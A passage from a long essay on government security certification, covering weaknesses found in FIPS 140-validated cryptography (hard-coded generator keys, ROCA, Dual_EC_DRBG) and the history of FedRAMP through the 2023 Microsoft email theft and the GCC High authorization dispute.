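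The evidence against the other 11 vendors is weaker. One told the researchers that its fixed key was only for self-tests, and another kept the key in tamper-proof memory, where an attacker would have trouble reading it. But Cohney and colleagues argue that the laboratories, which had access to all of these policies, should have noticed the problem. NIST told the researchers that laboratories had conflicts of interest because vendors paid them, and that the skills and workload of laboratory staff were also a problem.

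The standard was also at fault because none of its requirements ruled out a hard-coded key, so a tester who noticed one had little basis for failing the product. NIST said it was moving to automated tests, which would leave less room for lenient judgments. However, the output of a generator with a hard-coded key looks random to anyone who does not know the key, so someone still has to inspect the design.

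### ROCA: primes that were too predictable

An RSA public key is the product of two large prime numbers, and its security depends on nobody being able to work out what they are. Infineon, one of the three largest makers of secure chips, supplied a software library that generated such keys on identity cards and in laptops. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith’s Attack*, found that every prime the library produced had the form

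p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a known number, the product of the first several dozen primes, and only k and a vary. M is almost as large as the prime itself, which leaves little room for variation. In the shortest keys they studied, each prime was 256 bits long but had only 99 bits of randomness. Infineon had probably chosen this form to generate keys faster on small chips.

An attacker guesses *a*, which gives part of the prime, and calculates the rest using Don Coppersmith's technique. The researchers found a smaller substitute for *M* that made the number of guesses manageable. *ROCA* (2017), a summary by CRoCS, the research group that led the work, estimated that breaking a 1024-bit key would cost $40 to $80 and a 2048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000. Breaking 2048-bit keys would be too expensive for mass attacks, but a criminal or a government with a valuable target could afford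 it.

The affected chips had FIPS 140-2 certificates and Common Criteria certificates above EAL5, a level at which a product is meant to resist moderately capable attackers. Yet the researchers found the flaw without source code, by looking for statistical patterns in a large number of keys. The primes were genuine and the keys worked, so a test that only checked whether a key could make valid signatures would have found nothing wrong. Nemec and colleagues also criticize the certification process for giving products credit when their designs are hard for attackers to obtain. Secrecy may have kept some attackers away, but it also delayed the discovery by at least five years.

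Many products used chips with the library. More than half of a sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens had vulnerable keys on their identity cards, as did all 4,414 foreign e-residents in a separate sample. Many cards stored the library in read-only memory, so nobody could replace it after the cards were issued.

Certificates did not help Estonia learn of the flaw quickly. The researchers told Infineon in February 2017, and in June an Austrian firm's incident report went to all EU members. But the report named two other certified products. The chip in Estonia's cards used the same library but had a separate certificate. According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the Estonian government learned of the flaw in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the cards.

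Certified components can also fail when someone combines them badly. In the Minerva attack, researchers measured how long a smartcard with both kinds of certificate took to sign messages, and used the timings to recover its private keys. The card used a certified cryptographic toolbox that offered secure functions and faster ones without the same protection. The card's developers had probably called the fast ones by mistake.

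### Dual_EC_DRBG: a suspect standard

NIST's own list of approved random number generators included Dual_EC_DRBG. A vendor could implement it perfectly, pass every test and still be exposed.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it multiplies P by its secret state to get the next state, and multiplies Q by the same state to get the output. If whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q, that person can multiply an output by d to get the generator's next state, and from then on can predict everything it produces. Nobody else can tell from the points whether anyone knows d. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described this possible backdoor in 2007.

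In 2013 the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had subverted the standard. Cohney and colleagues note that there is no way to verify this, and that nobody has published the original document naming the generator. NIST withdrew its support for Dual_EC_DRBG after the reports and removed it from the standard in June 2015.

Later that year, the network equipment company Juniper revealed that someone had planted malicious values for the generator in its ScreenOS software. The values probably let the intruder decrypt private network traffic. The incident shows that attackers could exploit the generator's design in practice, but not that NIST's original values contained a backdoor.

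Because NIST decided which algorithms to approve, a bad choice could spread to every vendor that wanted to sell to the government. Vendors could choose other approved generators, which limited the damage from Dual_EC_DRBG. Cohney and colleagues knew of only two notable products that used it, ScreenOS and a library from the security company RSA.

### When a fix costs the certificate

OpenSSL's developers ran into the conflict between patching and validation in 2007, about nine months after agencies first got a usable validated version. The module had a weakness in the way it seeded its random number generator, and one of the generator's self-tests had a bug. OpenSSL (2008), the module's security policy, dates the patched version to November 2007.

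The developers prepared one fix that corrected the faulty line of code and another that worked around it from outside the algorithm's boundary, which they hoped would avoid another review. According to Linux Today's *When Worlds Collide*, the validation program revoked the module's status anyway. The program promised to handle the corrected version quickly, and Marquess expected that to take about a week. Until the review was finished, agencies had to choose between a module with a known weakness and one without a certificate, which NIST would treat as no encryption.

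The next generation of the module had equally strict terms. Its certificate, reproduced by sec-certs, a website that collects certification documents, prohibits any change to the source files. Anyone who corrected a single line before building the module would no longer have a validated product. This protects buyers from careless or malicious changes, but it also prevents useful repairs.

Validation could also keep agencies from using a better product. After Heartbleed, OpenSSL's developers overhauled the library and produced version 1.1. Private companies were free to adopt the more secure version, but in July 2016 it still had no validated module, and Route Fifty reported that using it in federal systems would be against the law. SafeLogic took on the work of getting it through testing.

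Putting less code inside the boundary can reduce the conflict. OpenSSL 3 keeps its validated cryptography in a separate component, so developers can fix the rest of the library without changing that component. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* concludes that, of a dozen security flaws fixed in versions 3.0.1 to 3.0.7, eleven did not affect the validated component and one might.

Those judgments need careful reading because two of the eleven flaws affected types of processor that the validation did not cover, so a user with one of those processors could still be vulnerable. Another flaw was introduced in version 3.0.4, which was not validated. The delay helped in that case, since agencies using the older validated code never received the bug.

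### What vulnerability records show

The sec-certs project at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic has tried to measure how often certified products turn out to be vulnerable, which individual cases cannot establish. Its software collects documents for both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certificates, but its published vulnerability analysis covers only Common Criteria.

Janovsky and colleagues gathered 5,356 certificates, of which 1,631 were active. Their program compared each product's name, vendor and version with the product records in the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalog of security flaws. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

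| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Common Criteria certificates examined | 5,356 |
| Certificates matched to a product record | 684 |
| Certificates with at least one known vulnerability | 362 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities in those products | 3,114 |

The program could match only 13% of the certificates to any product record, and just over half of those had a known vulnerability. That is about 7% of all the certificates, which is a minimum because the program could not check the rest. The share among matched certificates is probably too high for certified products in general, since products often enter the database because someone has reported a flaw in them. The smartcard industry rarely reports flaws there, so the researchers left smartcards out of most of the analysis.

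About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The most common type was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. The mix of programming mistakes was similar to that in open-source software. This fits the complaint in the 2006 review of the American scheme that evaluators spent too little time looking for common programming errors.

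Products evaluated at higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities. The correlation between assurance level and average severity was −0.28, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation between assurance level and the number of vulnerabilities was close to zero. Stricter evaluation may have prevented some of the worst flaws, but products at higher levels also tend to be of different types, and the researchers did not separate the two explanations or compare certified products with similar uncertified ones. The program also counted flaws anywhere in a product, including parts that the evaluation had excluded.

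The project also examined 25 updates to certified products that had vulnerabilities. One vendor fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all were public before it. In another update, the vendor left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions so that users would keep it turned off. Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the scope of the certificate but gave their reasons only in confidential reports.

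### Forcing out old algorithms

Validation has done more to retire weak cryptography than to find hidden flaws. NIST can announce that it will stop accepting an algorithm after a certain date, and vendors that want federal customers then have to replace it. Without such a deadline, old algorithms can stay in use for decades after cryptographers find flaws in them, as the RC4 cipher and the MD5 and SHA-1 hash functions did.

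The X9.31 generator shows that this works, though slowly. NIST deprecated it in 2011 and removed it from the approved list in January 2016, 18 years after Kelsey's warning. Six of the twelve vendors with suspect keys dropped it in later versions. But of the random number generator certificates issued between 2008 and 2016, 47% were still for X9.31, even though newer approved methods were available. Cohney and colleagues suggest that once NIST had decided to retire the generator, it had little incentive to correct the description that vendors were still following. The cost of a new certificate may also have discouraged vendors from replacing it.

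NIST also began moving away from short keys in 2011 and has since set dates for several other methods. In September 2020, it moved modules to the historical list if they relied on an outdated standard for generating RSA keys, or if they had been tested under that standard for RSA signatures with keys shorter than 4096 bits, including 1024-bit keys. NIST's current schedule for testing RSA decryption starts at 2048 bits.

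Triple-DES, a strengthened form of DES, the algorithm that the original FIPS 140 covered in 1982, lasted longer. At the end of 2023, NIST stopped accepting new modules that used Triple-DES for encryption. It then moved FIPS 140-3 modules that did so to the historical list but exempted those validated under FIPS 140-2. Agencies may still use Triple-DES to decrypt old data.

### The change to FIPS 140-3

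The change to FIPS 140-3 further strained a program that was already slow. In September 2020, just before laboratories began submitting modules under the new standard, NIST acknowledged a "significant backlog". Its review had taken six to twelve weeks in 2007. A Fortinet module for wireless access points waited 183 days from May 2025 for its review to begin, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Nearly a year after joining the queue, it still had no certificate.

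In June 2024 NIST introduced interim validations for modules that vendors had submitted before that January. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page, updated in April 2026, credits these validations with greatly speeding up the work, but they last two years instead of five, so vendors must renew or replace them sooner. NIST also expects a standard submission format that software can process automatically to reduce the backlog.

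NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed 181 modules in the queue on November 30, 2026, and listed 172 of them by name.

| Stage | Modules |
|---|---|
| Waiting for review to begin | 13 |
| Under review | 69 |
| Laboratory answering reviewers' comments | 52 |
| Government program handling the answers | 19 |
| Waiting for resubmission | 13 |
| Paying fees or completing the certificate | 6 |

Nine of the 13 modules waiting for review had joined the queue in the previous five weeks, so the wait for a review to begin seems to have shortened. The other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. NIST does not start a review until the laboratory has paid the fee, which might explain the delay. No module had been in the review stage for more than about four months, but the list does not show how long the whole process takes. Laboratory testing takes additional time, and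 NIST's *IUT List*, which covers modules still in testing, states that the program does not know when their reports will arrive.

These delays mattered more as September 21, 2026 approached, because NIST planned to move all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to the historical list after that date. Agencies could keep using those modules in existing systems, but the rule reduced their choice of products for new projects. In June, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which certifies voting machines, warned in *Use of “Historical” FIPS modules* (2026) that the change presented a challenge for its own work.

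Agencies also need modules with post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. At the end of November 2026, three modules in the queue had post-quantum cryptography in their names. Two, from Code Siren, had been waiting since July for their laboratory to resubmit them or answer comments. The government program was considering the laboratory's answers on the third, from SafeLogic. Other modules in the queue may also include such algorithms.

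## FedRAMP and the single review of cloud services, 2011 to 2023

The earlier mandates covered products that an agency installed and controlled. By 2010 agencies were starting to rent computing over the Internet instead. A cloud service runs on the provider's machines, many customers share it, and the provider can change it at any time. The government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, to review each cloud service once on behalf of every agency.

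### Many reviews of the same service

In December 2010 the White House announced a "Cloud First" policy in its *25 Point Implementation Plan to Reform Federal IT*. According to Nextgov's *25-Point Plan for Overhauling IT Contracts* (2010), each agency had three months to choose three services to move to the cloud, then 12 months to move one and 18 months to move the other two.

Before an agency used any of these services, one of its officials had to issue an authorization, a formal decision that the service may handle government data. Each agency did its own review, even when another had just examined the same service. The CIO Council's *Proposed Security Assessment & Authorization for U.S. Government Cloud Computing* (2010), a draft by the committee of agencies' technology chiefs, called this redundant because all customers of a shared service get the same protections. Agencies also interpreted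 the federal rules differently, and some of their extra requirements conflicted on a single system. The draft proposed to "authorize once, use many", so that many agencies could rely on one authorization.

The White House budget office (OMB) made this a requirement a year later. VanRoekel (2011), in *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments*, ordered agencies to use FedRAMP whenever they authorized a cloud service and to write its requirements into their contracts. Services already in use had two years to comply after the program opened in June 2012. The order exempted clouds that were housed in a federal building and served only one agency.

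Providers accepted one demanding review in exchange for easier access to the whole federal market. Agencies got security evidence that somebody else had collected, but each still had to read it and sign its own authorization.

VanRoekel also required each agency to send the federal chief information officer a yearly list of cloud services that could not meet the requirements, with reasons and proposed solutions. These lists could have given the government a central record of exceptions, which the C2 policy had lacked. But when GAO examined FedRAMP in 2019, OMB was not collecting data on how many cloud services agencies used outside the program.

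### How a service got authorized

A provider first had to establish how much harm a security failure could do. The potential harm determined the service's impact level and its baseline, the list of controls (safeguards and procedures) it needed. The control counts below are for the baselines FedRAMP adopted in 2023, and the last column uses figures from GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024).

| Impact level | Expected harm from a failure | Controls | Authorizations at 24 large agencies, April 2023 |
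|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | 156 | 102 (7%) |
| Moderate | Serious | 323 | 1,120 (76%) |
| High | Severe or catastrophic, as in police or emergency systems | 410 | 256 (17%) |

The rest of the process went as follows:

1. The provider wrote a security plan, which defined the boundary of the service and described how it met each control. A separate summary divided the work between provider and customer. For example, the provider might encrypt stored files while the agency decided which employees could open them.
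2. The provider hired a third-party assessor, an accredited firm that tested the controls and reported the results. The provider then listed the weaknesses and gave dates for fixing them.
3. The provider took one of two routes to approval. A joint board of technology chiefs from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA) selected services likely to be in wide demand, reviewed them in depth and issued provisional authorizations. Other providers needed a sponsor, an agency willing to do the first review and authorize the service. FedRAMP's program office at GSA then checked the sponsor's work.
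4. Other agencies could read the same documents, decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and issue their own authorizations.
5. Continuous monitoring followed. The provider posted monthly updates, including its progress on known weaknesses, and had a core group of controls tested again at least once a year. In 2015 this group had 97 controls.

Continuous monitoring let a cloud provider repair a flaw without losing its authorization. Repairs had been a problem under the Orange Book and FIPS 140, whose approvals covered one fixed version of a product. FedRAMP approval was also less absolute than an Orange Book rating, because an official could authorize a service with known weaknesses if the plan for fixing them seemed adequate.

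The assessors had the same conflict of interest as Common Criteria laboratories. Even so, 22 of the 23 agencies surveyed for GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) called third-party assessments beneficial. Providers later told GAO that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently, and one said it had been hard to find an assessor that suited its priorities and budget. That provider may have been looking for a lenient firm, or it may just have been concerned about price. In 2023 FedRAMP introduced new training for assessors and planned to check whether the firms had qualified staff.

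### Design, operations and paperwork

FedRAMP took its controls from a NIST catalog. The 2010 draft sorted them into 17 families, which fall roughly into three groups.

| Main concern | Control families |
|---|---|
| How the service works | Access control; log-in; audit logs; protection of systems and communications |
| How people run it | Training; configuration; contingency planning; incident response; maintenance; storage media; buildings; personnel; system integrity |
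| How managers plan and review it | Planning; risk assessment; security assessment and authorization; acquisition |

Only four of the families are mainly about technical design, although they contain some of the longest lists of controls. The acquisition family also covers how a provider develops its systems, so the division is not exact. Procedures matter more for a cloud service than for a boxed product because the provider runs the service every day. Even a well-designed service is unsafe if nobody installs updates or responds to an intrusion.

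FedRAMP's baselines include some of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, such as least privilege, as controls. But they have little like the Orange Book's class B3 requirement for a simple central mechanism. A provider could keep a complicated service and add safeguards around it, as vendors had done to reach C2.

Every control also required documentation. FedRAMP had its own templates, and one provider told GAO it had to write entirely new security documentation for the program. The monitoring records were copy-protected PDFs, Word files and spreadsheets, which agencies could not easily load into their automated security tools, so staff had to open each one and check that it was current. In the 2019 report, 21 of 23 agencies said continuous monitoring needed improvement, and 36 of 47 providers reported difficulty with it.

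### Growing use and weak enforcement

The 24 largest civilian and military agencies had 390 FedRAMP authorizations in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. Each authorization is one agency's decision to use a service. There were 300 authorized services by April 2023, and the average service had about five authorizations from this group, so reuse was considerable but far from universal. Six of the agencies had at least 100 authorizations each, while 13 had fewer than 50.

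Reviews apparently became faster too. The program reported that its average time to authorization fell from 24 months to 12, according to Route Fifty's *FedRAMP use grows, but not enough, GAO says* (2019).

OMB had required agencies to use FedRAMP for all their cloud services by June 2014, but four years later, 15 of the 24 agencies GAO surveyed said they used services without a FedRAMP authorization. One agency used 90 of these services, and the other 14 used 157 in total. In a separate survey, 31 of the 47 cloud providers that responded said agencies had used their unauthorized services during fiscal year 2017.

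Some officials said their agencies used unauthorized services because they could not find an authorized one that met their needs. Others said that providers would not pay for a review without more federal customers, or that the agency needed a service before its review was finished. OMB did not penalize these agencies and told GAO that it had no mechanism for enforcing its guidance. GAO replied that OMB could and should hold agencies accountable.

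For the first quarter of fiscal year 2023, nine agencies, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, reported using unauthorized services, and 14 reported using none. This looks like an improvement on 2018, but the reports may be incomplete. The departments of the Treasury and Veterans Affairs both told GAO they had used unauthorized services, yet neither was among the nine. They may have been describing a different period, but OMB had not yet made sure that agencies' reports were accurate.

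### What agencies did with the evidence

A shared review protects an agency only if the agency reads it and sets up its own side of the service properly. In 2019 GAO examined the documents for ten systems at four agencies. All ten had a summary showing which controls were the agency's and which were the provider's. But nine of the security plans did not fully describe the agency's controls, and only three of the assessment reports summarized all the relevant test results. GSA left out the results for 17 controls on one of its systems.

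In seven of the ten cases, the agency had not sent the program office a letter authorizing the cloud service. Without that letter, the office might not know which agencies to warn if a provider had a security incident or lost its authorization.

These gaps in records do not prove that the systems were easy to attack, and the ten systems were not a representative sample. Another audit, GAO's *Cloud Security* (2023), examined four agencies' security practices, such as incident response planning. None of the agencies had fully implemented all of these practices for its systems.

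The quality of the original reviews also varied. Officials told GAO that the joint board took longer than individual agencies but seemed to examine services in more detail. Some agencies found inconsistencies in the documents and did extra work themselves, although FedRAMP was supposed to end such duplication.

### The cost of going first

Eight of the 13 providers GAO approached estimated what they had spent on authorizations between 2020 and 2022. The estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaled about $12.4 million. The lowest and highest are hard to compare because companies counted different things. One reported $367,000 for its assessor alone, while a small business reported $3 million for its assessor, staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure.

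Sponsoring agencies gave estimates for 59 services.

| Sponsor | Services | Estimated cost to the agency per service |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Administration | 2 | $18,000 on average |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2 | $16,000 on average |
| Health and Human Services, department level | 16 | $69,000 on average |
| Homeland Security | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 |
| Veterans Affairs | 27 | $380,000 on average |
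| Treasury | 5 | $205,000 to $706,000 |

Agencies also used different methods, and Homeland Security and Treasury included the cost of authorizing their own systems that used the service. OMB had never told agencies how to track these costs, so it could not establish whether FedRAMP had met one of its main goals, saving money. In the earlier survey, however, 21 of 23 agencies said that reusing the joint board's work had reduced their costs.

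The sponsoring agency paid for a review that every later agency could use at almost no cost. Four providers, two of them small businesses, told GAO that agencies wanted their services but did not want to sponsor them. OpenSSL's users had faced the same problem before DARPA agreed to pay for validation. The joint board could have solved this by sponsoring every provider, but it accepted only the services it considered most useful across government.

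This arrangement favored companies that already had federal customers. A large provider could spread the cost over many sales and ask an agency it knew to sponsor it. A new company might need a sponsor to win federal business but have trouble attracting one without existing federal customers. GAO surveyed only companies that had pursued authorization, so the results do not show how many small companies decided not to try.

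### The 2022 Act

Until December 2022, FedRAMP was based on an OMB memorandum. Congress then put it into law through the FedRAMP Authorization Act, part of the annual defense bill. The Act replaced the joint board with a FedRAMP Board, whose members OMB appoints, and created an advisory committee with members from government and industry. It gave GSA a year to find a way to automate security assessments and reviews.

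The Act also required agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment was adequate for their own authorizations. This strengthened the case for reusing assessments but made the quality of the first review more important. In October 2023, OMB published draft rules to carry out the Act, and in July 2024 it replaced the 2011 memorandum.

### Separate clouds and wider adoption

Many companies had built their services for commercial customers and had to change them for FedRAMP. Eight providers told GAO that this was costly and slow, and two had to replace their encryption processes to meet the FIPS 140 rules. Four said they had to duplicate functions, such as finding and managing vulnerabilities, in separate commercial and government environments.

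A separate government cloud can protect government data from faults elsewhere in a company's network. But unlike the C2 features of ordinary operating systems, its safeguards don't protect private customers. Companies can still apply what they learn to their other services, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

FedRAMP's requirements spread more clearly through other purchasing rules. Since 2016, defense contractors that store certain sensitive military information in an outside cloud have had to use one with security equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate baseline. Texas created its own version, TX-RAMP, for state agencies, and a nonprofit called StateRAMP adapted the model for state and local governments. These rules gave providers more customers over whom to spread the cost of a review, but they also meant that any gap in the federal baseline could affect many more buyers.

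### Did authorized services suffer fewer breaches?

No published study appears to show that FedRAMP-authorized services have fewer breaches than similar unauthorized ones. The comparison would be difficult because authorized services may attract more capable attackers and providers do not disclose every incident.

The closest evidence on whether FedRAMP improved security is agencies' opinions. In the 2019 report, 11 agencies said it had made their data more secure, 10 said security had stayed the same, one said it had become worse, and two did not answer. The agency that reported worse security said it had less control over its data and less insight into how the provider protected it. The agencies were comparing security before and after moving their data to an authorized cloud, so some of the reported improvement may have come from the move itself.

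### The theft of officials' email in 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read mail in Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft's FedRAMP-authorized Office 365. They broke into the accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents.

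When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The email system checks the signature and lets the holder in. The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so they could make their own tokens. Stronger encryption would not have helped, because the signatures were mathematically valid.

Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage, and it had no automatic warning about old keys. A separate flaw made the email system for organizations accept passes signed with a consumer key. Together, these failures gave the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the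 hackers had got the key.

The State Department discovered the theft before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert that searched a mailbox access log, and the alert went off in June 2023. The department had this log only because it paid for a premium government license. Agencies with cheaper licenses could not have run the same check.

The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and blamed Microsoft's security culture. It also found that the government's compliance rules did not consistently require sound handling of keys and tokens. Other cloud providers already used better methods. Google recorded the tokens it issued so that it could recognize forgeries, and it replaced keys automatically where possible. Amazon limited what each signing key could authorize. Google had redesigned its identity system after Chinese hackers attacked it in 2009, so it seems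 to have learned from that attack to take precautions that the federal baseline did not require.

The scope of the review may also have mattered. An assessor testing the email service that agencies bought would have had less reason to examine Microsoft's key system for consumers, just as a FIPS 140 laboratory had no reason to test OpenSSL's heartbeat code. But a flaw that Microsoft had not noticed connected the consumer key system to the agencies' email service.

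The theft shows that a service could pass a detailed review, undergo years of monitoring, and still lack basic protection for the keys on which every account depended. The single review offered little protection against such a gap, because agencies that relied on it would tend to miss the same problems. One theft cannot show whether FedRAMP reduces breaches overall, and the program may have prevented others that nobody recorded.

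The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine older authorizations, starting with widely used or especially sensitive services, and convene government experts for special reviews in high-impact cases. It also wanted FedRAMP to require providers to give customers security logs at no extra charge.

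## FedRAMP's GCC High decision and redesign, 2020 to 2026

The 2023 email theft involved GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud. By then FedRAMP had spent three years trying to review GCC High, which is meant for more sensitive data. In March 2026 the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of that review, based on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The case concerns the last step in a purchasing mandate, when someone has to reject a product that fails.

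### Three years of requests

GCC High bundles many Office 365 services, including Exchange Online and the meeting program Teams. The Justice Department chose it partly because department rules required a waiver for anyone who wasn't a US citizen to help run its systems. A third-party assessor and the department each evaluated the product, and Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, approved it in early 2020. The department soon deployed GCC High throughout its offices. In April, FedRAMP received the documents for a final check.

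FedRAMP had recently become stricter because GAO had found that some agencies' reviews were poor. Its reviewers asked Microsoft for data-flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Microsoft replied that drawing these for every service would be too hard, so the reviewers agreed to start with Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper about encryption strategy that did not show where along the data's path encryption began and ended. FedRAMP then supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams still lacked the detail the reviewers wanted. Members of the FedRAMP team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided such diagrams.

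John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the program, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the drawings, which he said meant something was always missing. Orange Book vendors had made a similar complaint. But FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template, and Microsoft's competitors apparently had little trouble. Microsoft says it found other ways to share the information.

Microsoft may not have had the diagrams. Two people who helped build cloud services for federal customers said the company's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which rested on decades-old code. Tony Sager, a former NSA computer scientist, said Amazon and Google had built their clouds from the ground up, while Microsoft's was not designed to separate secure parts from insecure ones. Microsoft says it runs a broader and older range of products than its rivals and is continuously untangling and hardening them.

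If Sager is right, better paperwork would not have solved the problem. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted simple designs so that someone could inspect every path through a system, which nobody can do if the company that built the system cannot trace where its data goes.

### What the assessors told FedRAMP

Microsoft hired Coalfire to assess GCC High and later replaced it with Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms admitted in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to report such problems in confidence, because it knew they might not want to criticize a paying client in an official report.

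Kratos stands by its official recommendation of GCC High. It says that it would never approve a product it could not fully examine and that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams, and it does not consider its talks with FedRAMP a back channel. Coalfire declined to comment, and Microsoft says it knew of no private warnings. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training.

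GSA told ProPublica that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that assessors should record problems as formal findings so the provider can fix them. The evidence for the private warnings is mainly one anonymous reviewer's account. If that account is accurate, it supports Ross Anderson's objection to vendor-paid evaluation more directly than the Common Criteria reviews did.

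### Rejection and reversal

After the 2023 theft, the White House called Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director. Conrad understood from the call that the White House would support him if he held Microsoft to the same standard as other companies, and that FedRAMP would be in political trouble if hackers broke into any service it had authorized. In October 2023 he told Microsoft that the review was over and that it would have to start again if it still wanted authorization. He wrote that his staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, but still did not have the diagrams. Since 480 hours is about 12 weeks of work for one person, most of the three years was spent waiting.

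The two sides met at GSA's headquarters that December. Rogers, by then the Justice Department's chief information officer, sat with Bergin across the table from Conrad. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the department and the assessor. He later told ProPublica that if FedRAMP distrusted auditors it had approved, it should take the matter up with them. Rogers backed him. Microsoft, which hired Rogers in 2025, says that she still believes FedRAMP improperly dismissed her staff's extensive evaluations, and that her hiring had no connection with the case. Her department had practical reasons to want an authorization, since it depended on GCC High and, without FedRAMP's approval, Rogers would have taken much of the blame for a serious hack.

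Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's permanent director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review within about a month. A new team set the diagrams aside and tried to examine evidence from Microsoft directly. It finished reviewing only Exchange Online and Teams, but found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

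FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024, with conditions for continued oversight. An attached cover report listed deficiencies and warned agencies of unknown risks. Microsoft says that it has met the conditions and that FedRAMP never sent it the team's criticism.

ProPublica did not establish that anyone had stolen data from GCC High, and a poorly documented system may still be secure. But in 2025 Justice officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers in China to service its government systems, including GCC High. The department had chosen the product with its citizenship rule in mind. Microsoft acknowledges that its written security plan omitted these engineers, although it says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice.

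### Why refusal had become so costly

An agency could start using a cloud service as soon as its own official approved it, before FedRAMP had checked it, so GCC High gained customers throughout a review that lasted almost five years. FedRAMP's public marketplace listed GCC High as "in process", which amounted to free advertising, and other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that the service met federal standards.

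GCC High also spread to defense contractors, because the Pentagon required them to use clouds that met FedRAMP standards. Microsoft marketed it as meeting those standards and sold it to companies such as Boeing. When the review stalled, some contractors feared they were breaking the rules and could lose their contracts. Pentagon officials began calling FedRAMP to ask about it.

By late 2024, a refusal would have hurt agencies and contractors as well as Microsoft. In its summary, the review team cited the effect on agencies as a reason to authorize and called conditional authorization a "better value". The delay had weakened FedRAMP's position, whether or not anyone intended it. Microsoft also had reason to want a quick decision, since Bergin complained that the wait was holding back sales.

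FedRAMP could still have refused to authorize GCC High. Agencies had kept using the product after Conrad ended the review, so the lack of an authorization had not forced them to disconnect it. FedRAMP could also have set Microsoft a deadline in 2020, when GCC High had few government users, or authorized only the services it had managed to examine. It might have asked OMB to stop more agencies from adopting GCC High until Microsoft supplied the evidence, although OMB had never enforced its cloud rules.

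FedRAMP set no limit on how long agencies could use a service while it was under review. FIPS 140 had been stricter, because from 1997 agencies could not buy a module until it had its certificate.

### The dispute over FedRAMP's job

OMB's memorandum of July 2024 called for an expert program that could "analyze and validate the security claims" of cloud providers, including claims about their complex architectures and encryption. GSA now describes a smaller role, telling ProPublica that FedRAMP's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the memorandum, said the public would not expect FedRAMP to call itself a paper-pusher after a security failure.

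FedRAMP began moving toward the smaller role before the Trump administration took office. In its review of fiscal year 2025, FedRAMP (2025) said that nearly 90 services were waiting when the year began, but it had planned to complete only 50 authorizations. Some final decisions had taken almost two years. By December 2024, when it authorized GCC High, clearing this backlog was its overriding priority. Its board let final reviews focus on giving agencies the information they needed, "instead of FedRAMP trying to eliminate all risk".

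There is a good case for letting agencies decide, since they know how sensitive their data is and how they will use a service. The Orange Book also left that decision to local officials, but its evaluators judged whether the product met the criteria. If FedRAMP mainly checks that the information is complete, each agency has to judge the service itself, and ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff to do so. The 2022 Act also requires agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate. In practice, an assessor whom the provider pays may make the main judgment.

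### How four agencies handled their share

GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) examines whether four agencies did their part to protect data in the cloud. It covers two systems at each agency, a platform for building software and a ready-made application. The auditors looked for continuous monitoring, plans for responding to security incidents, and service agreements, which set performance targets for the provider and penalties for missing them.

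| Agency | Continuous monitoring | Incident response | Service agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Full for both systems | Full for both | Full for both |
| State | Full for one, partial for one | Full for one, partial for one | Full for both |
| Veterans Affairs | Partial for both | Partial for both | Partial for one, none for one |
| Small Business Administration | Partial for both | Partial for both | Full for one, none for one |

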